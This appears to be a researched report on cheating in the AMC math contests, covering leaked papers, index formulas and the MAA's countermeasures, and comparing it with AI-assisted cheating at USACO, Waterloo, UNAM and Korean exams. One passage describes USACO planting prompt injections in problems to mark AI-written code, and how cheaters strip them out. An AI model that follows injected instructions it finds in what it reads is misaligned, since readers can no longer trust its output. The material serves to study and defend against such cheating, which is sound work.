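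| 2000 | 166,908 (single version) | none | 4,817 |
| 2002 | 103,070 | 33,407 | not listed |
| 2005 | 83,728 | 44,303 | 2,577 |
| 2008 | 78,560 | 41,609 | 2,498 |
| 2025 | 20,438 | about 16,000 | 1,840 |

The first row comes from MAA's *AMC 10/12 Statistical Results for 2000*, and the other older figures come from MAA results pages and annual summaries. The 2025 12A figures come from Tatler, and the 12B figure is an estimate from the tail test. A student who took both versions is counted twice.

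Total entries fell by 28% from 2000 to 2008, and by about 70% from 2008 to 2025. Some of the second fall may come from a change in counting. The totals from the 2000s seem to include some schools abroad, such as those in Taiwan, while the MAA now keeps foreign results out of its system.

The most recent drop in AMC 12 participation looks small. The blogger michael-hldr put it at about 5% and described participation as stagnant. If that figure applies to the latest 12A, the loss is about 1,100 students, less than 2% of the fall since 2008. Models could not reliably solve contest problems until late 2024, so AI can have caused little of the rest. Older forms of cheating could have driven some students away before then, but there is no sign that they drove away this many.

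Another possible explanation is that many schools stopped giving the exam to whole classes and left it to their math teams. From 2008 to 2025, the number of schools giving the 12A fell by about a quarter, while the average number of students per school fell from 31 to 11. The MAA also moved the contest from February to November in 2021, which may have put off some schools.

Bought scores do more harm in a smaller field. In 2008, when 5,183 students qualified from the 12A, 300 buyers would have taken about 6% of the places, compared with about 9% in 2025.

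The programme as a whole is much healthier than the AMC 12. The MAA's impact report for 2024 counted 160,000 participants in the United States and Canada across all levels of the AMC, and another 150,000 in other countries (MAA, 2025). Nearly half of the 300,000 students the MAA advertises are abroad, and growth there could hide a decline at home.

Participation trends differ among other contests. The Putnam, the MAA's contest for undergraduates, grew by more than 300 participants to 4,335 in December 2025, according to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026). The Canadian Open Mathematics Challenge lost nearly a thousand participants from 2024 to 2025, according to michael-hldr, so a contest can evidently shrink without a scandal as large as the AMC's.

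The 2025 figures come too early to show how students reacted to that year's cheating. Schools had registered before the exam, and most families learned about the perfect scores only afterwards. The November 2026 AMC 12 was the first that students could have skipped in response, so its participation figures will be a much better test of whether they are leaving.

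## What has the MAA changed, and has it worked?

Most of the MAA's changes affect the later rounds and how it uses AMC scores. For the 2025-26 cycle, it gave the AMC less weight in choosing olympiad entrants, and in March 2026 it moved the olympiads to supervised regional sites. For 2026-27, it set the AIME cutoffs in advance and, by one student's account, stopped counting AMC scores toward olympiad qualification. The MAA still delivers the AMC exam to students much as it did in 2025.

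### A smaller weight for the AMC

The USAMO index used to be the AMC 12 score plus 10 times the AIME score. For 2025-26, the MAA raised the multiplier to 20. It made the same change to the USAJMO index, which uses the AMC 10 score. A perfect AMC score now makes up a third of the highest possible index (150 of 450 points) instead of half.

Suppose one student buys a perfect 150 on the AMC 12 and then honestly gets 8 questions right on the AIME, while another, without cheating, scores 105 on the AMC 12 and 11 on the AIME.

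| Rule | Buyer (150 and 8) | Honest student (105 and 11) | Extra AIME answers needed to overcome 45 AMC points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: AMC + 10 × AIME | 230 | 215 | 5 |
| 2025-26: AMC + 20 × AIME | 310 | 325 | 3 |
| 2026-27: AIME alone | 8 | 11 | 1 |

The buyer finishes 15 points ahead under the old formula and 15 points behind under the 2025-26 formula. But a bought score still helped in 2025-26, since one more correct answer on the AIME would have put the buyer ahead, 330 to 325.

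The old formula gave students with perfect AMC scores a large advantage. Judging by the figures in the 2024-25 qualification petition, a student who took the 12A that year needed an index of about 222 to reach the USAMO. Someone with a perfect 150 could qualify with 8 right answers on the AIME, while someone with 105 needed 12. Rachel Chen, a senior who had scored 150, told the student newspaper CHS Globe that with such a score there was "almost no way I cannot qualify." She had not reviewed for the AIME and believed this hurt her result.

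Kyle McCord, a math teacher interviewed for the same article, expected the AIME to predict results in the next round better than the AMC does. That is plausible even if no one cheated, because AIME questions are harder and students have more time to think about each one, as they do with olympiad problems. His expectation depends on students earning their AIME scores honestly.

### The AIME paper that appeared early

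Doubling the weight of the AIME also doubled the index points a student could gain from stolen AIME answers. A student who cheated to raise an AIME score from 5 to 13 would have gained 80 index points under the old formula and 160 in 2025-26, more than a perfect AMC score added.

The MAA gave competition managers access to the AIME much closer to the exam than it did for the AMC. Kristin Morris, its marketing director, told Tatler that managers received the AIME "just 30 minutes before the exam window opened." Most managers could open the 2025 AMC 12A a full day ahead. Half an hour is enough to print a 15-question paper, but it gives a dishonest manager little time to get answers and send them to buyers.

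The MAA gave the AIME I on February 5, 2026, and the AIME II on February 11 for students who could not make the first date, according to MAA's *2025-26 AIME Thresholds Are Now Available*. Tatler verified that the AIME II paper was online at 5:46 a.m. Pacific time on the day of the exam. Tatler says the testing window opened at 11:00 a.m., but the MAA gives 10:30 a.m. Pacific, which better fits Tatler's description of the leak as "nearly five hours" early. By the MAA's schedule, the paper was online 4 hours and 44 minutes before any student could start, and more than four hours before any manager should have had it.

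Morris and Tatler could both be right, in which case the source was probably not a manager with ordinary access. Someone involved in writing, checking or hosting the exam could have leaked it, or a flaw in the MAA's platform could have let a user open the file early. Morris may also have described the normal schedule without mentioning exceptions for certain sites.

The leak could also have come from a sitting abroad. The leaked copy appeared at 9:46 p.m. Beijing time, before the official start at 2:30 a.m. the next day. A foreign partner that ignored the required common time might have been holding the exam then or have just finished. No direct evidence supports this or any of the other explanations. Tatler did not name the website where the paper appeared or explain how it checked the file, and the statement it published from Morris does not address the early copy.

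It is also unclear how many students used the paper, or whether the MAA looked for unusual scores on the AIME II. Its olympiad invitation notice congratulated participants in both exams and did not mention a leak. The MAA may set different olympiad cutoffs for different versions of the exam when their scores differ significantly, so if cheating raised scores on the AIME II, it may also have raised the cutoff for everyone who took it, including honest students.

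The AIME has no more supervision than the AMC. Students normally take it at the same site, where a teacher, coach or librarian can supervise, so someone there who helped students cheat on the AMC in November could do it again on the AIME in February. A student who buys the AIME answers has to memorize only 15 numbers of up to three digits.

### Supervised sites for the olympiads

In March 2026, students took the USAMO and USAJMO at official regional sites for the first time. The MAA chose 29 hosts from more than 60 applicants, most of them universities, and invited about 600 students. It picked the sites so that 95% of students would be within 120 miles of one. For those farther away, Jane Street's sponsorship helped pay for a hotel or, in extreme cases, a flight.

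In its announcement, the MAA presented the sites as a chance for students to meet others with the same interest and experience something like the IMO, and did not mention cheating. It was more direct in its guidance for contestants, where it called common dates "essential to maintaining fairness and protecting the integrity of the exams." Every site started at 1:00 p.m. Eastern on both days, and the MAA offered no alternate date. Students had to leave communication devices outside the room and could not carry paper in or out.

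The common start removes the advantage of taking the exam in a later time zone. Having so few sites also makes an early leak by a host much less likely. If each site has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is about 3% for 29 sites, compared with 84% for the schools that gave the 2025 AMC 12A.

The Washington State site had 36 students and about one supervisor for every four, its director, Danny Shi, told Tatler. Supervisors checked photo IDs, kept the bathrooms free of phones and used metal detectors to find hidden phones and smartwatches. Shi said the MAA's community, including parents and former members of the US olympiad team, had sent many tips that led to these measures.

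Shi called the measures "highly effective" and said that, to his knowledge and judging by the scores, nobody cheated at his site. He also said some students "got scared and did not even show up" because they realized they could not cheat. Shi was in a good position to judge what happened at his site, though he was also judging his own work. It is less clear how he knew why the absent students stayed away.

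Shi told Tatler that students got around the rules at some sites without metal detectors by planting phones in boxes of toilet seat covers or hiding smartwatches in their sleeves. Others copied the problems, took them to the bathroom and sent photographs to someone outside.

The problems from both olympiads were on at least two Discord servers 20 minutes after the start. Within 30 minutes they had reached at least eight platforms with a combined 1,511 members. Most of those members cannot have been contestants, since the MAA invited only about 600 students. The times Tatler reports are all after the start, although it also wrote that a student with a phone or smartwatch could have seen the problems several hours before the exam.

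A leak 20 minutes into the exam helps only students who can get a reply inside the room, but they would still have had more than four hours that day to use it. Copying a whole proof from a watch is much harder than remembering a multiple-choice answer, though a strong student might need only the main idea. With AI, the person sending help from outside no longer has to be a mathematician.

The regional sites therefore seem to have worked well against early leaks but unevenly against cheating during the exam. Metal detectors at every site are an obvious next step. Matching Washington's level of supervision would require about 150 supervisors for 600 students, which is realistic. The same ratio would require nearly 1,400 supervisors for an AIME with 5,500 students and more than 5,000 for the 2025 AMC 12A, so the MAA could not easily extend it to the earlier rounds.

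### Fixed cutoffs for 2026-27

Since November 2026, students have needed 100 on the AMC 10 or 85 on the AMC 12 to reach the AIME, regardless of how many others qualify. Pedersen reported that the MAA made the change to combat cheating and leaks. *What is the AIME?* (Cheng, 2026), a guide from the test preparation company Achievable, gives the same scores for the 2027 AIME.

The evidence that the MAA will choose olympiad entrants by AIME score alone is weaker. It comes from David Roytman-Kidron, the assistant captain at Stuyvesant, who explained the new system to Pedersen. In June 2026, the MAA's page for the 2026-27 contests listed exam dates and security measures but neither of the new rules. A month earlier, its policies page still described AIME cutoffs that depended on each year's results.

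No student can score exactly 85 or 100, because every AMC score is a multiple of 1.5. The lowest qualifying scores are therefore 85.5 on the AMC 12 and 100.5 on the AMC 10. By Areteem's figures, the AMC 12A cutoff was also 85.5 in 2022 and 2023, so the MAA has returned to that level. The AMC 10 cutoff is slightly lower than usual. Pengi lists cutoffs of 102 and 103.5 for 2020 and says 105 appeared several times from 2023 to 2025.

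A fixed cutoff stops buyers from taking AIME places from honest students. If 300 buyers reach 85, every honest student who reaches 85 still qualifies. By a rough estimate from the 2025 average and top 5% line, a cutoff of 85 would have admitted about 4,700 students from that year's 12A, compared with about 3,200 at the actual cutoff of 96.

But buying an AIME place has become easier. A student who leaves the other questions blank now needs only 11 right answers on the AMC 12, compared with 13 on the 2025 12A and 14 on the 12B. Buyers also know the cutoff before the exam and can aim for a score safely above it. A score of 87 looks ordinary, so the MAA would have much more trouble spotting it than a perfect 150. If the number of perfect scores returns to normal in the November 2026 results, that could mean buyers have become more careful.

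Fixed cutoffs also make each exam's difficulty matter more. Under the old system, the MAA could lower the cutoff after a hard exam. If it now keeps the cutoff at 85, a hard exam will keep out honest students who would have qualified in another year, and an easy one could greatly increase the number of AIME qualifiers. Leo Won, a Stuyvesant sophomore, still preferred the new system because students know how close they are to the goal when they study.

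Ballard, the Lakeside coach, told Tatler that the MAA once advanced everyone who scored above 100, then aimed for a fixed number of students, and later switched to a percentage. In 2016, according to the petition *Change the AMC 12B cutoff to 100*, the MAA set the 12B cutoff at 106.5 although its website had said that 100 was enough. The petitioners said that this kept more than 700 students out of the AIME and that the MAA reworded the website after the contest.

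### More pressure on the AIME

If only the AIME counts toward olympiad qualification, AMC points beyond the AIME cutoff no longer help a student qualify. That removes one reason to buy a perfect score, though students may still want one for an award, a university application or a contest such as Math Prize for Girls. Weak students also still have a reason to buy enough answers to reach the AIME.

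For strong students, the AMC is now nearly a pass-fail test. "The AMC just lost all its meaning," said Roytman-Kidron, who had qualified for the AIME before. He also saw a benefit, since one student's high AMC score can no longer keep another out of the AIME or an olympiad.

Pedersen wrote that the AIME will stop cheaters because cheating is much harder there. The early copy of the 2026 AIME II is good evidence against relying on this. Buyers with that paper and a correct answer key could have got any score they wanted, and under the new rule a high enough AIME score alone would qualify them for an olympiad. In 2025-26, points earned honestly on the AMC could offset a small part of a cheater's advantage on the AIME, but they no longer can.

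Each AIME answer also matters more without an AMC score to separate students. The AIME has only 16 possible scores, from 0 to 15, so in a field of 5,500, more than a hundred students could easily share a score near the olympiad cutoff. One stolen answer could lift someone past all of them. It is unclear how the MAA will separate ties, or whether it will admit everyone with the same score.

According to Cheng, the MAA has also split the AIME from a single three-hour paper into two 90-minute parts. If supervisors collect the first part before they hand out the second, a student who photographs the paper early in the exam can send out only half the questions. The split would not protect against someone who gets both parts before the exam, as seems to have happened with the whole AIME II in February 2026.

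Students will take the first AIME under these rules in 2027, so nobody can yet say whether the change has reduced cheating there. As of early December, no newspaper appears to have reported a leak of the November 2026 AMC. This is weak evidence that the papers stayed secret, because Tatler gained access to the leaked 2025 AMC 12A only in December 2025 and published its findings in February 2026.

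### What the MAA left alone

The MAA has changed much less about how students take the AMC. On its 2026-27 page, it promises better digital security, shorter release windows, stricter vetting of new sites and managers, and staff to follow up on reports of cheating. MAA's *2025 AMC 10/AMC 12 Teacher's Manual* (2025) also introduced multi-factor login for managers. The extra login step can stop someone who has only a manager's password, but it can't prevent a manager from selling the paper.

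A shorter release window gives managers less time with the paper before the exam, but it does not shorten the testing window, which was still almost 16 hours in the MAA's policies in May 2026. The student campaigner interviewed by El Estoque wanted the MAA to shorten the testing window and limit the contest to schools and trusted centers. A shorter testing window would reduce cheating between early and late sittings, though scheduling would be harder for schools in different time zones.

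Manish Mishra, the co-founder of Random Math, told El Estoque that every contest should be on paper, with students' devices put away. The MAA still lets sites choose the digital format. A paper-only rule would stop students from opening an AI model in another browser tab, but not from using answers they memorized at home. It could also make early leaks harder to prevent, because managers would still need an early copy to print. Some Lakeside students suggested a fully online AMC, which would remove the need for early printing but put a computer in front of every student.

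### The dispute over transparency

The MAA did not publish the scores students needed to reach the 2026 USAMO and USAJMO, although it had in earlier years. M. Tip Phaovibul, a member of its USAMO committee, confirmed this in an online message, according to Tatler. The MAA did not answer the newspaper's questions about why it withheld the cutoffs or how it set them.

Contestants tried to work out the cutoffs themselves. Raymond Z., a Lakeside student, helped collect self-reported scores in a spreadsheet and estimated the cutoff as the highest index among students who had qualified for neither olympiad. Some students with lower indices had qualified for the USAMO. Two students reported an index of 378, but only one qualified. Rumors spread that the MAA had handpicked some entrants.

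Several innocent explanations could account for why only one of the two students with a reported 378 qualified. Under the 2025-26 formula, a student who reached the AIME through the AMC could get 378 only with 138 on the AMC and 12 on the AIME. But the two students may have taken different versions of either exam, and the MAA's rules allow a different cutoff for each version. One may have taken the AMC 10, which counts toward the USAJMO and not the USAMO. The student who qualified may also have entered as a top-scoring girl or as a nominee from the USA Mathematical Talent Search. Self-reported scores can also be wrong.

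The MAA made the confusion worse by publishing two different formulas. Its policies page still gave the old multiplier of 10 in May 2026, after the MAA had used 20 to choose that year's entrants. Tatler's explanation of the index also used 10, though no student could have reached 378 with that multiplier.

Students had already complained about the selection rules the year before. *Petition to Change Criteria to Ensure Fairness in 2024-2025 USA(J)MO Qualification* objected to a new policy for students in the talent search, which is open-book. The policy let them qualify for the USAJMO with 9 or 10 correct answers on the AIME, or for the USAMO with at least 11. In earlier years, even a perfect talent search score had counted as only 100 on the AMC. The petitioners called the change sudden and said the open-book format was more vulnerable to cheating.

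Mishra wants the MAA to publish the name and scores of every olympiad qualifier. He told El Estoque that people should be able to ask why someone with 150 on the AMC 12 and 12 or 13 on the AIME got zero on the olympiad, and that fear of such a result would deter many cheaters. It might, but an honest student with little practice in proofs can also get zero, and publishing the score would expose that student to accusations. The MAA could publish how AIME scores compare with olympiad scores without naming anyone, which would show whether an unusual number of high scorers had failed under closer supervision.

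In the December 2025 reply to Ballard that Tatler quoted, the MAA's main defense was that disclosing some of its security efforts "would compromise their effectiveness." That is a good reason to keep detection methods secret. If buyers knew that the MAA compared a student's scores on the A and B exams, for example, they could buy both or deliberately do worse on one.

The argument is much weaker for olympiad cutoffs, because publishing them would not obviously reveal how the MAA finds cheaters. The MAA could use hidden cutoffs to leave out a student it suspected without formally accusing them, but there is no evidence that it did this, and an honest student left out that way would have no chance to respond. Raymond told Tatler that if the MAA released the cutoffs, "at least then people would understand what happened." When students are selected by AIME score alone, contestants should be able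 to work out most cutoffs by comparing a few dozen results, so the MAA would gain very little by withholding them again.

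## How have other contests and exams fared?

AI can help people cheat by answering questions during an exam or by solving a stolen paper beforehand. The 2025 AMC 12A paper leaked in advance. In most other recent cases, students seem to have used AI during the exam, and how easily they could do this depended on who was watching and what devices they had.

| Exam | Supervision | Main way AI could help |
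|---|---|---|
| Repêchage, Canada | None; a week at home | Live questions |
| USA Computing Olympiad, online rounds | None; at home if students choose | Live questions |
| Canadian Computing Competition | Teacher in the room, online computers | Live questions |
| Mexican university entrance exam, 2026 | Remote, partly by AI | Live questions, possibly leaked ones too |
| South Korean tax accountancy exam, 2026 | In person | Live questions, through a hidden camera |
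| AMC 12A, 2025 | In person | Stolen paper |

### Exams taken at home

The Repêchage gave a second chance to students who had narrowly missed direct entry to the Canadian Mathematical Olympiad. The Canadian Mathematical Society (CMS) invited about 75 students a year. They had a week at home to solve a set of problems, usually eight, and show their working. Roughly 20 went on to the olympiad. CMS ended the contest after the February 2026 edition.

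Bradford, the New York student who thinks AI has barely affected supervised contests, wrote that the cutoff had reached a perfect score for the first time and that cheating concerns then ended the test. But the cutoff that year was 81%, according to the organiser (CMS, 2026), and CMS did not mention AI or cheating in its closure notice. It said that it would invite more students directly from the Canadian Open Mathematics Challenge (COMC), the supervised contest that comes first, and could then hold the olympiads earlier, before the March school break. CMS may have had other reasons that it preferred not to publish.

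Scores did rise in the last year, with the median going from 55% in 2025 to 63% in 2026 and the cutoff from 71% to 81%. CMS promoted a larger share of entrants in 2026 (19 of 66, or 29%) than in 2025 (21 of 83, or 25%), so the higher cutoff was not a result of greater selectivity. AI could explain the rise, but so could easier problems. A median of 63% also suggests that most entrants did not have nearly perfect help. Still, a take-home proof contest would have been hard to defend for much longer, because AI can now write nearly perfect olympiad proofs.

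A course at Brown University in the United States provides much clearer evidence of what happens without supervision. Kim (2026), in *‘갑자기 똑똑해진 학생들’ 세계가 난리...만점 3배 늘자 5.8만명 재시험* on the South Korean news site Insight, reported that the economics professor Roberto Serrano let students take the 2026 midterm at home after a campus shooting. The average was 96 out of 100, and many answers resembled ones that AI produced. Serrano then announced an in-person final and said he would void the midterm if the two sets of scores were not similar. Eighteen students dropped the course and nine missed the final. The 59 who took it averaged 48.6. The fact that finals are often harder than midterms is unlikely to explain a fall of nearly half.

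### The USA Computing Olympiad

The USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) chooses the American team for the International Olympiad in Informatics, the programming counterpart of the IMO. Its regular rounds are online, and each stays open for four days. The rules ban generative AI, but a student named Jayden said in *University of Waterloo withholds prestigious coding competition results over suspected AI cheating* (Look, 2025) that he could take USACO contests from home, with no locked screen and full access to websites.

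The Saratoga Falcon reported that GPT-5 could solve almost 70% of USACO problems and that cheats had inflated the cutoffs. It gave no count of cheats or comparison of cutoffs, so the scale of the problem is unclear. It also described two ways in which USACO looks for them:

- Software called MOSS compares submitted programs and flags pairs that are suspiciously similar. This works best against students who copy from each other, because an AI model can write the same method in many different ways.
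- "Prompt injections" are instructions placed in a problem for an AI model to follow, for instance by leaving a telltale mark in its code. They catch a student who pastes in the whole problem and submits the answer unread, but a careful cheat can remove them.

USACO also restricts start times. According to its *2025-2026 Finalists Announced* (2026), American students who wanted a certified score in the top two divisions, gold and platinum, had to start at noon Eastern time on Saturday, when the organisers first released those problems. This prevents students from getting the questions from someone who started the day before, but it doesn't stop a student at home from asking an AI model.

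The fixed start may also have contributed to technical problems. In a discussion on xiaowuc1's blog, a contestant complained that the site had crashed before they could submit a partial solution. In a message posted in the same discussion, USACO's Brian Dean apologised for a surge in load near the end of the certified window. Dean said the staff had not yet found the cause, but having everyone finish at about the same time probably didn't help.

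The more important change came at the end of the season, when USACO held a supervised final, the US Open, on March 28, 2026, for the top American students from the online rounds. USACO chose the finalists for the training camp mainly by their results on it. According to the student newspaper Harker Aquila, this final replaced a fourth online contest. USACO also moved all platinum students back to gold at the start of the season. Until then, promotion to platinum had been permanent, so a student who cheated their way into platinum once could benefit for years.

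USACO's announcement did not present these changes as a response to cheating, but a student who relies on AI can no longer expect to reach the training camp without also doing well under supervision. Such a student can still take someone else's invitation to the final, much as a buyer of AMC answers could take a place in the AIME.

### A teacher in the room, but an online computer

The 2025 Canadian Computing Competition, a three-hour programming exam that students take at school, had problems even though it was supervised. The University of Waterloo's Centre for Education in Mathematics and Computing (CEMC), which runs the contest, decided not to publish that year's official results.

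The co-chairs, J.P. Pretti and Troy Vasiga, wrote that many students had submitted code they had not written, "relying instead on forbidden external help." In a longer quotation in Slashdot's *Canadian University Cancels Coding Competition Over Suspected AI Cheating*, they said they were withholding the results because ranking students "would neither be equitable, fair, or accurate." They did not mention AI in either passage. A university spokesperson, David George-Cosh, told Look that the rules prohibited AI and other external tools, but would not say on the record which tools students had used or how many had broken the rules.

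michael-hldr describes the episode as large-scale cheating with generative AI, which goes further than Waterloo's published statements. AI is still the most plausible explanation. Students write their programs on internet-connected computers, and GitHub's coding assistant Copilot can work inside the program they use to write code. Jayden, who took the contest that year, recalled one teacher watching eight students, with no strict barrier to opening websites or bringing in code. A teacher who can see every student may still not notice a few lines of suggested code on a screen. Waterloo did not report a leaked paper, so this appears to be a case of live help.

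By withholding the results, Waterloo avoided having to decide who had cheated, but every honest student went without a result. Jayden said grade 12 students would suffer most because they could not try again. Waterloo considers strong performance in admissions, and the contest also helps select Canada's team for the International Olympiad in Informatics.

For 2026, CEMC asked supervisors to record students' screens. The recordings were optional, but CEMC strongly recommended them for students hoping to reach the Canadian Computing Olympiad, who might have to submit them before receiving an invitation. If a student had no recording, evidence of a broken rule was more likely to lead to disqualification. Free software takes one picture of the screen every two seconds, and a three-hour file can stay under 500 megabytes, but the recording would not show a phone under the desk.

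The organisers published rankings again that year. In CEMC's *Results Booklet* (2026), the best score on the Senior contest was 69 out of 75, and the average on the hardest question was 0.05 out of 15. If many students had used a strong model freely, more should have scored well on that question. On the Junior contest, 176 of 3,421 entrants (about 5%) had perfect scores, which is less reassuring. But its questions are easier and students choose their own level, so many of those scores may be honest. CEMC no longer publishes an honour roll for Juniors, which removes one reason to cheat.

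The number of Senior entrants fell 38%, from 3,947 in 2025 to 2,439 in 2026. michael-hldr thinks the withheld results may have put students off, but also points to a weaker technology job market and falling applications to computer science. Junior entries had already fallen by nearly 25% a year earlier, before Waterloo withheld any results. Still, the Senior drop is much larger than the recent change in AMC 12 participation, so withholding results may drive away more students than publishing results that many of them distrust.

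### Mexico's mass retest

The largest case came from the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), which moved its main entrance exam online for the first time in 2026, to help applicants who lived far from the capital. In January the university had assured the public that AI, human supervisors and outside certification would keep the process transparent, according to El Financiero's *UNAM defendió examen en línea meses antes de la polémica* (2026).

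About 158,000 people took the exam. Kim reported that the share who answered at least 100 of the 120 questions correctly rose from the usual 3.5% or so to 16.3%, and that perfect scores tripled. At the usual rate, about 5,500 applicants would have scored 100 or more, but nearly 26,000 did. UNAM annulled about 3,000 exams, which would account for only about a seventh of the excess even if all of them had high scores.

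Cabadas (2026), in *¿Cómo y para quiénes será el examen de control de la UNAM?*, reported that the AI supervision system had detected prohibited conduct. But Toribio (2026), in *UNAM admite posible uso de IA en examen de admisión*, found that UNAM had no separate category for AI use in its records and could not say how many exams it had annulled for that reason. Toribio's article on a university review of the exam, *UNAM puso su examen de ingreso bajo vigilancia de la IA* (2026), reported that UNAM had set no measure of effectiveness for the AI system when it hired the supplier and had not consulted its own specialists.

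Live use of AI at home is the most likely main cause of the high scores, but it may not be the only one. The newspaper Excélsior, which published both of Toribio's articles, also linked the crisis to a market in exam questions. If applicants bought questions in advance, the Mexican case is more like the AMC than it first appears.

UNAM suspended enrolment, and on July 31 its rector apologised and it announced an in-person retest, according to Periódico AM's *Repetirán examen de la UNAM de forma presencial; el rector ofrece disculpas* (2026). The new score decided who got in. UNAM called back everyone who had won a place. It also called rejected applicants whose scores would have met the historical minimum for their course and campus, according to El Imparcial's *UNAM aplicará examen presencial de control a aspirantes seleccionados y a rechazados* (2026). This gave a second chance to honest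 applicants whom cheats had pushed out.

About 58,000 people had to retake UNAM's exam, and some who had already won places marched in protest. Sites held the retest on different dates, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Concluye en León y Oaxaca examen presencial de la UNAM* (2026). Unless UNAM used different questions on each date, the retest had the same weakness as the AMC's long testing window.

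NPR's headline for an interview about the case, Peralta's *The AI cheating disaster that forced Mexico's top university back to pen and paper* (2026), seems to be wrong about the return to pen and paper. The rector, Leonardo Lomelí Vanegas, said the retest had used preloaded electronic devices, according to Cabadas's *UNAM aplicará pruebas presenciales para ingresar al bachillerato y la licenciatura* (2026). UNAM will use the same method for entrance exams until it can guarantee a secure online one. It did abandon the at-home exam. A review commission had recommended this, according to Tribuna's *UNAM vuelve a exámenes presenciales luego del fracaso de la prueba* (2026).

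### Hidden cameras in South Korea

About half a million South Korean students a year take the *suneung*, an eight-hour university entrance exam so important that the country reschedules flights around it. By November 2026, rumors had circulated for weeks that students planned to use AI devices in the exam room, according to *South Korea rocked by AI exam cheating* (Newkey-Burden, 2026), an article in The Week that draws on reports by the BBC and The Guardian.

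Four days before the *suneung*, the top scorer in a recent national tax accountancy exam confessed to cheating. He said he photographed the paper with a small hidden camera, had an AI model solve the questions, and read the answers off a hidden phone, so he did not need a stolen paper or an accomplice who knew tax law.

Education officials introduced a series of measures for the *suneung*, with only days to prepare supervisors. The education minister, Choi Kyo-jin, 72, resigned, saying he was too old to deal with such high-tech cheating. The man's confession concerned a different exam, so it is strong evidence that the method works but little evidence of how many *suneung* candidates used it.

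Supervisors can sometimes catch such devices without special equipment. During a medical school entrance exam at National Taiwan University in June 2026, a supervisor noticed a candidate in a hat and thick glasses staring closely at the paper for unusually long periods. Kim reported that the frames were very hot from the electronics inside, and the university disqualified the candidate. Better glasses will presumably run cooler, making them harder to detect by touch. Ian Bauckham, who heads England's exam regulator, Ofqual, has asked exam boards to train supervisors to deal with wearable devices before the 2027 exams.

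### What is different about the AMC?

The AMC shares some of these weaknesses. Students take the digital version on ordinary computers, as in the Canadian Computing Competition, and a hidden camera would work as well on a contest question as on a tax question. Both in Mexico and on the AMC 12A, an unusual number of high scores alerted the public to the problem.

Other contests and exams have most often responded by moving students into a supervised room. That would have done little for the AMC 12A, whose students were already in one, and screen recordings would not have caught students who arrived with memorized answers. The AMC's particular problem is that thousands of adults can open the paper before the exam.

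Canada's COMC is a more useful model for that problem. Under new rules, CMS gives supervisors in the Americas the questions at noon Eastern time. Students competing for prizes must start between 1:00 and 3:30 p.m. and have two and a half hours, so a student who uses the full time finishes no earlier than 3:30, when the last competitors must already have begun. Most overseas students take the contest later, in a separate division without prize money.

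The same approach would give the 75-minute AMC a 75-minute range of starting times. If the range opened at 1:00 p.m. Eastern in November, it would be 10:00 a.m. in California and 8:00 a.m. in Hawaii, so most American schools could manage it, though some would have to rearrange classes. A dishonest manager could still photograph the paper and have AI solve it within an hour. A human solver would have little time, so the remaining sellers would rely more on AI, but they would also have much less time to find buyers and deliver the answers.

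The MAA could also have held a retest, as Mexico did, by asking everyone with a perfect score on the 2025 AMC 12A to take a short new exam under close supervision. A few hundred students would have needed to take it, compared with 58,000 in Mexico, and the MAA brought roughly 600 students to supervised olympiad sites four months later. A retest would have missed buyers who deliberately scored lower, and an honest student could have done poorly on it, but it would have given students with genuine perfect scores a way to prove they had earned them.
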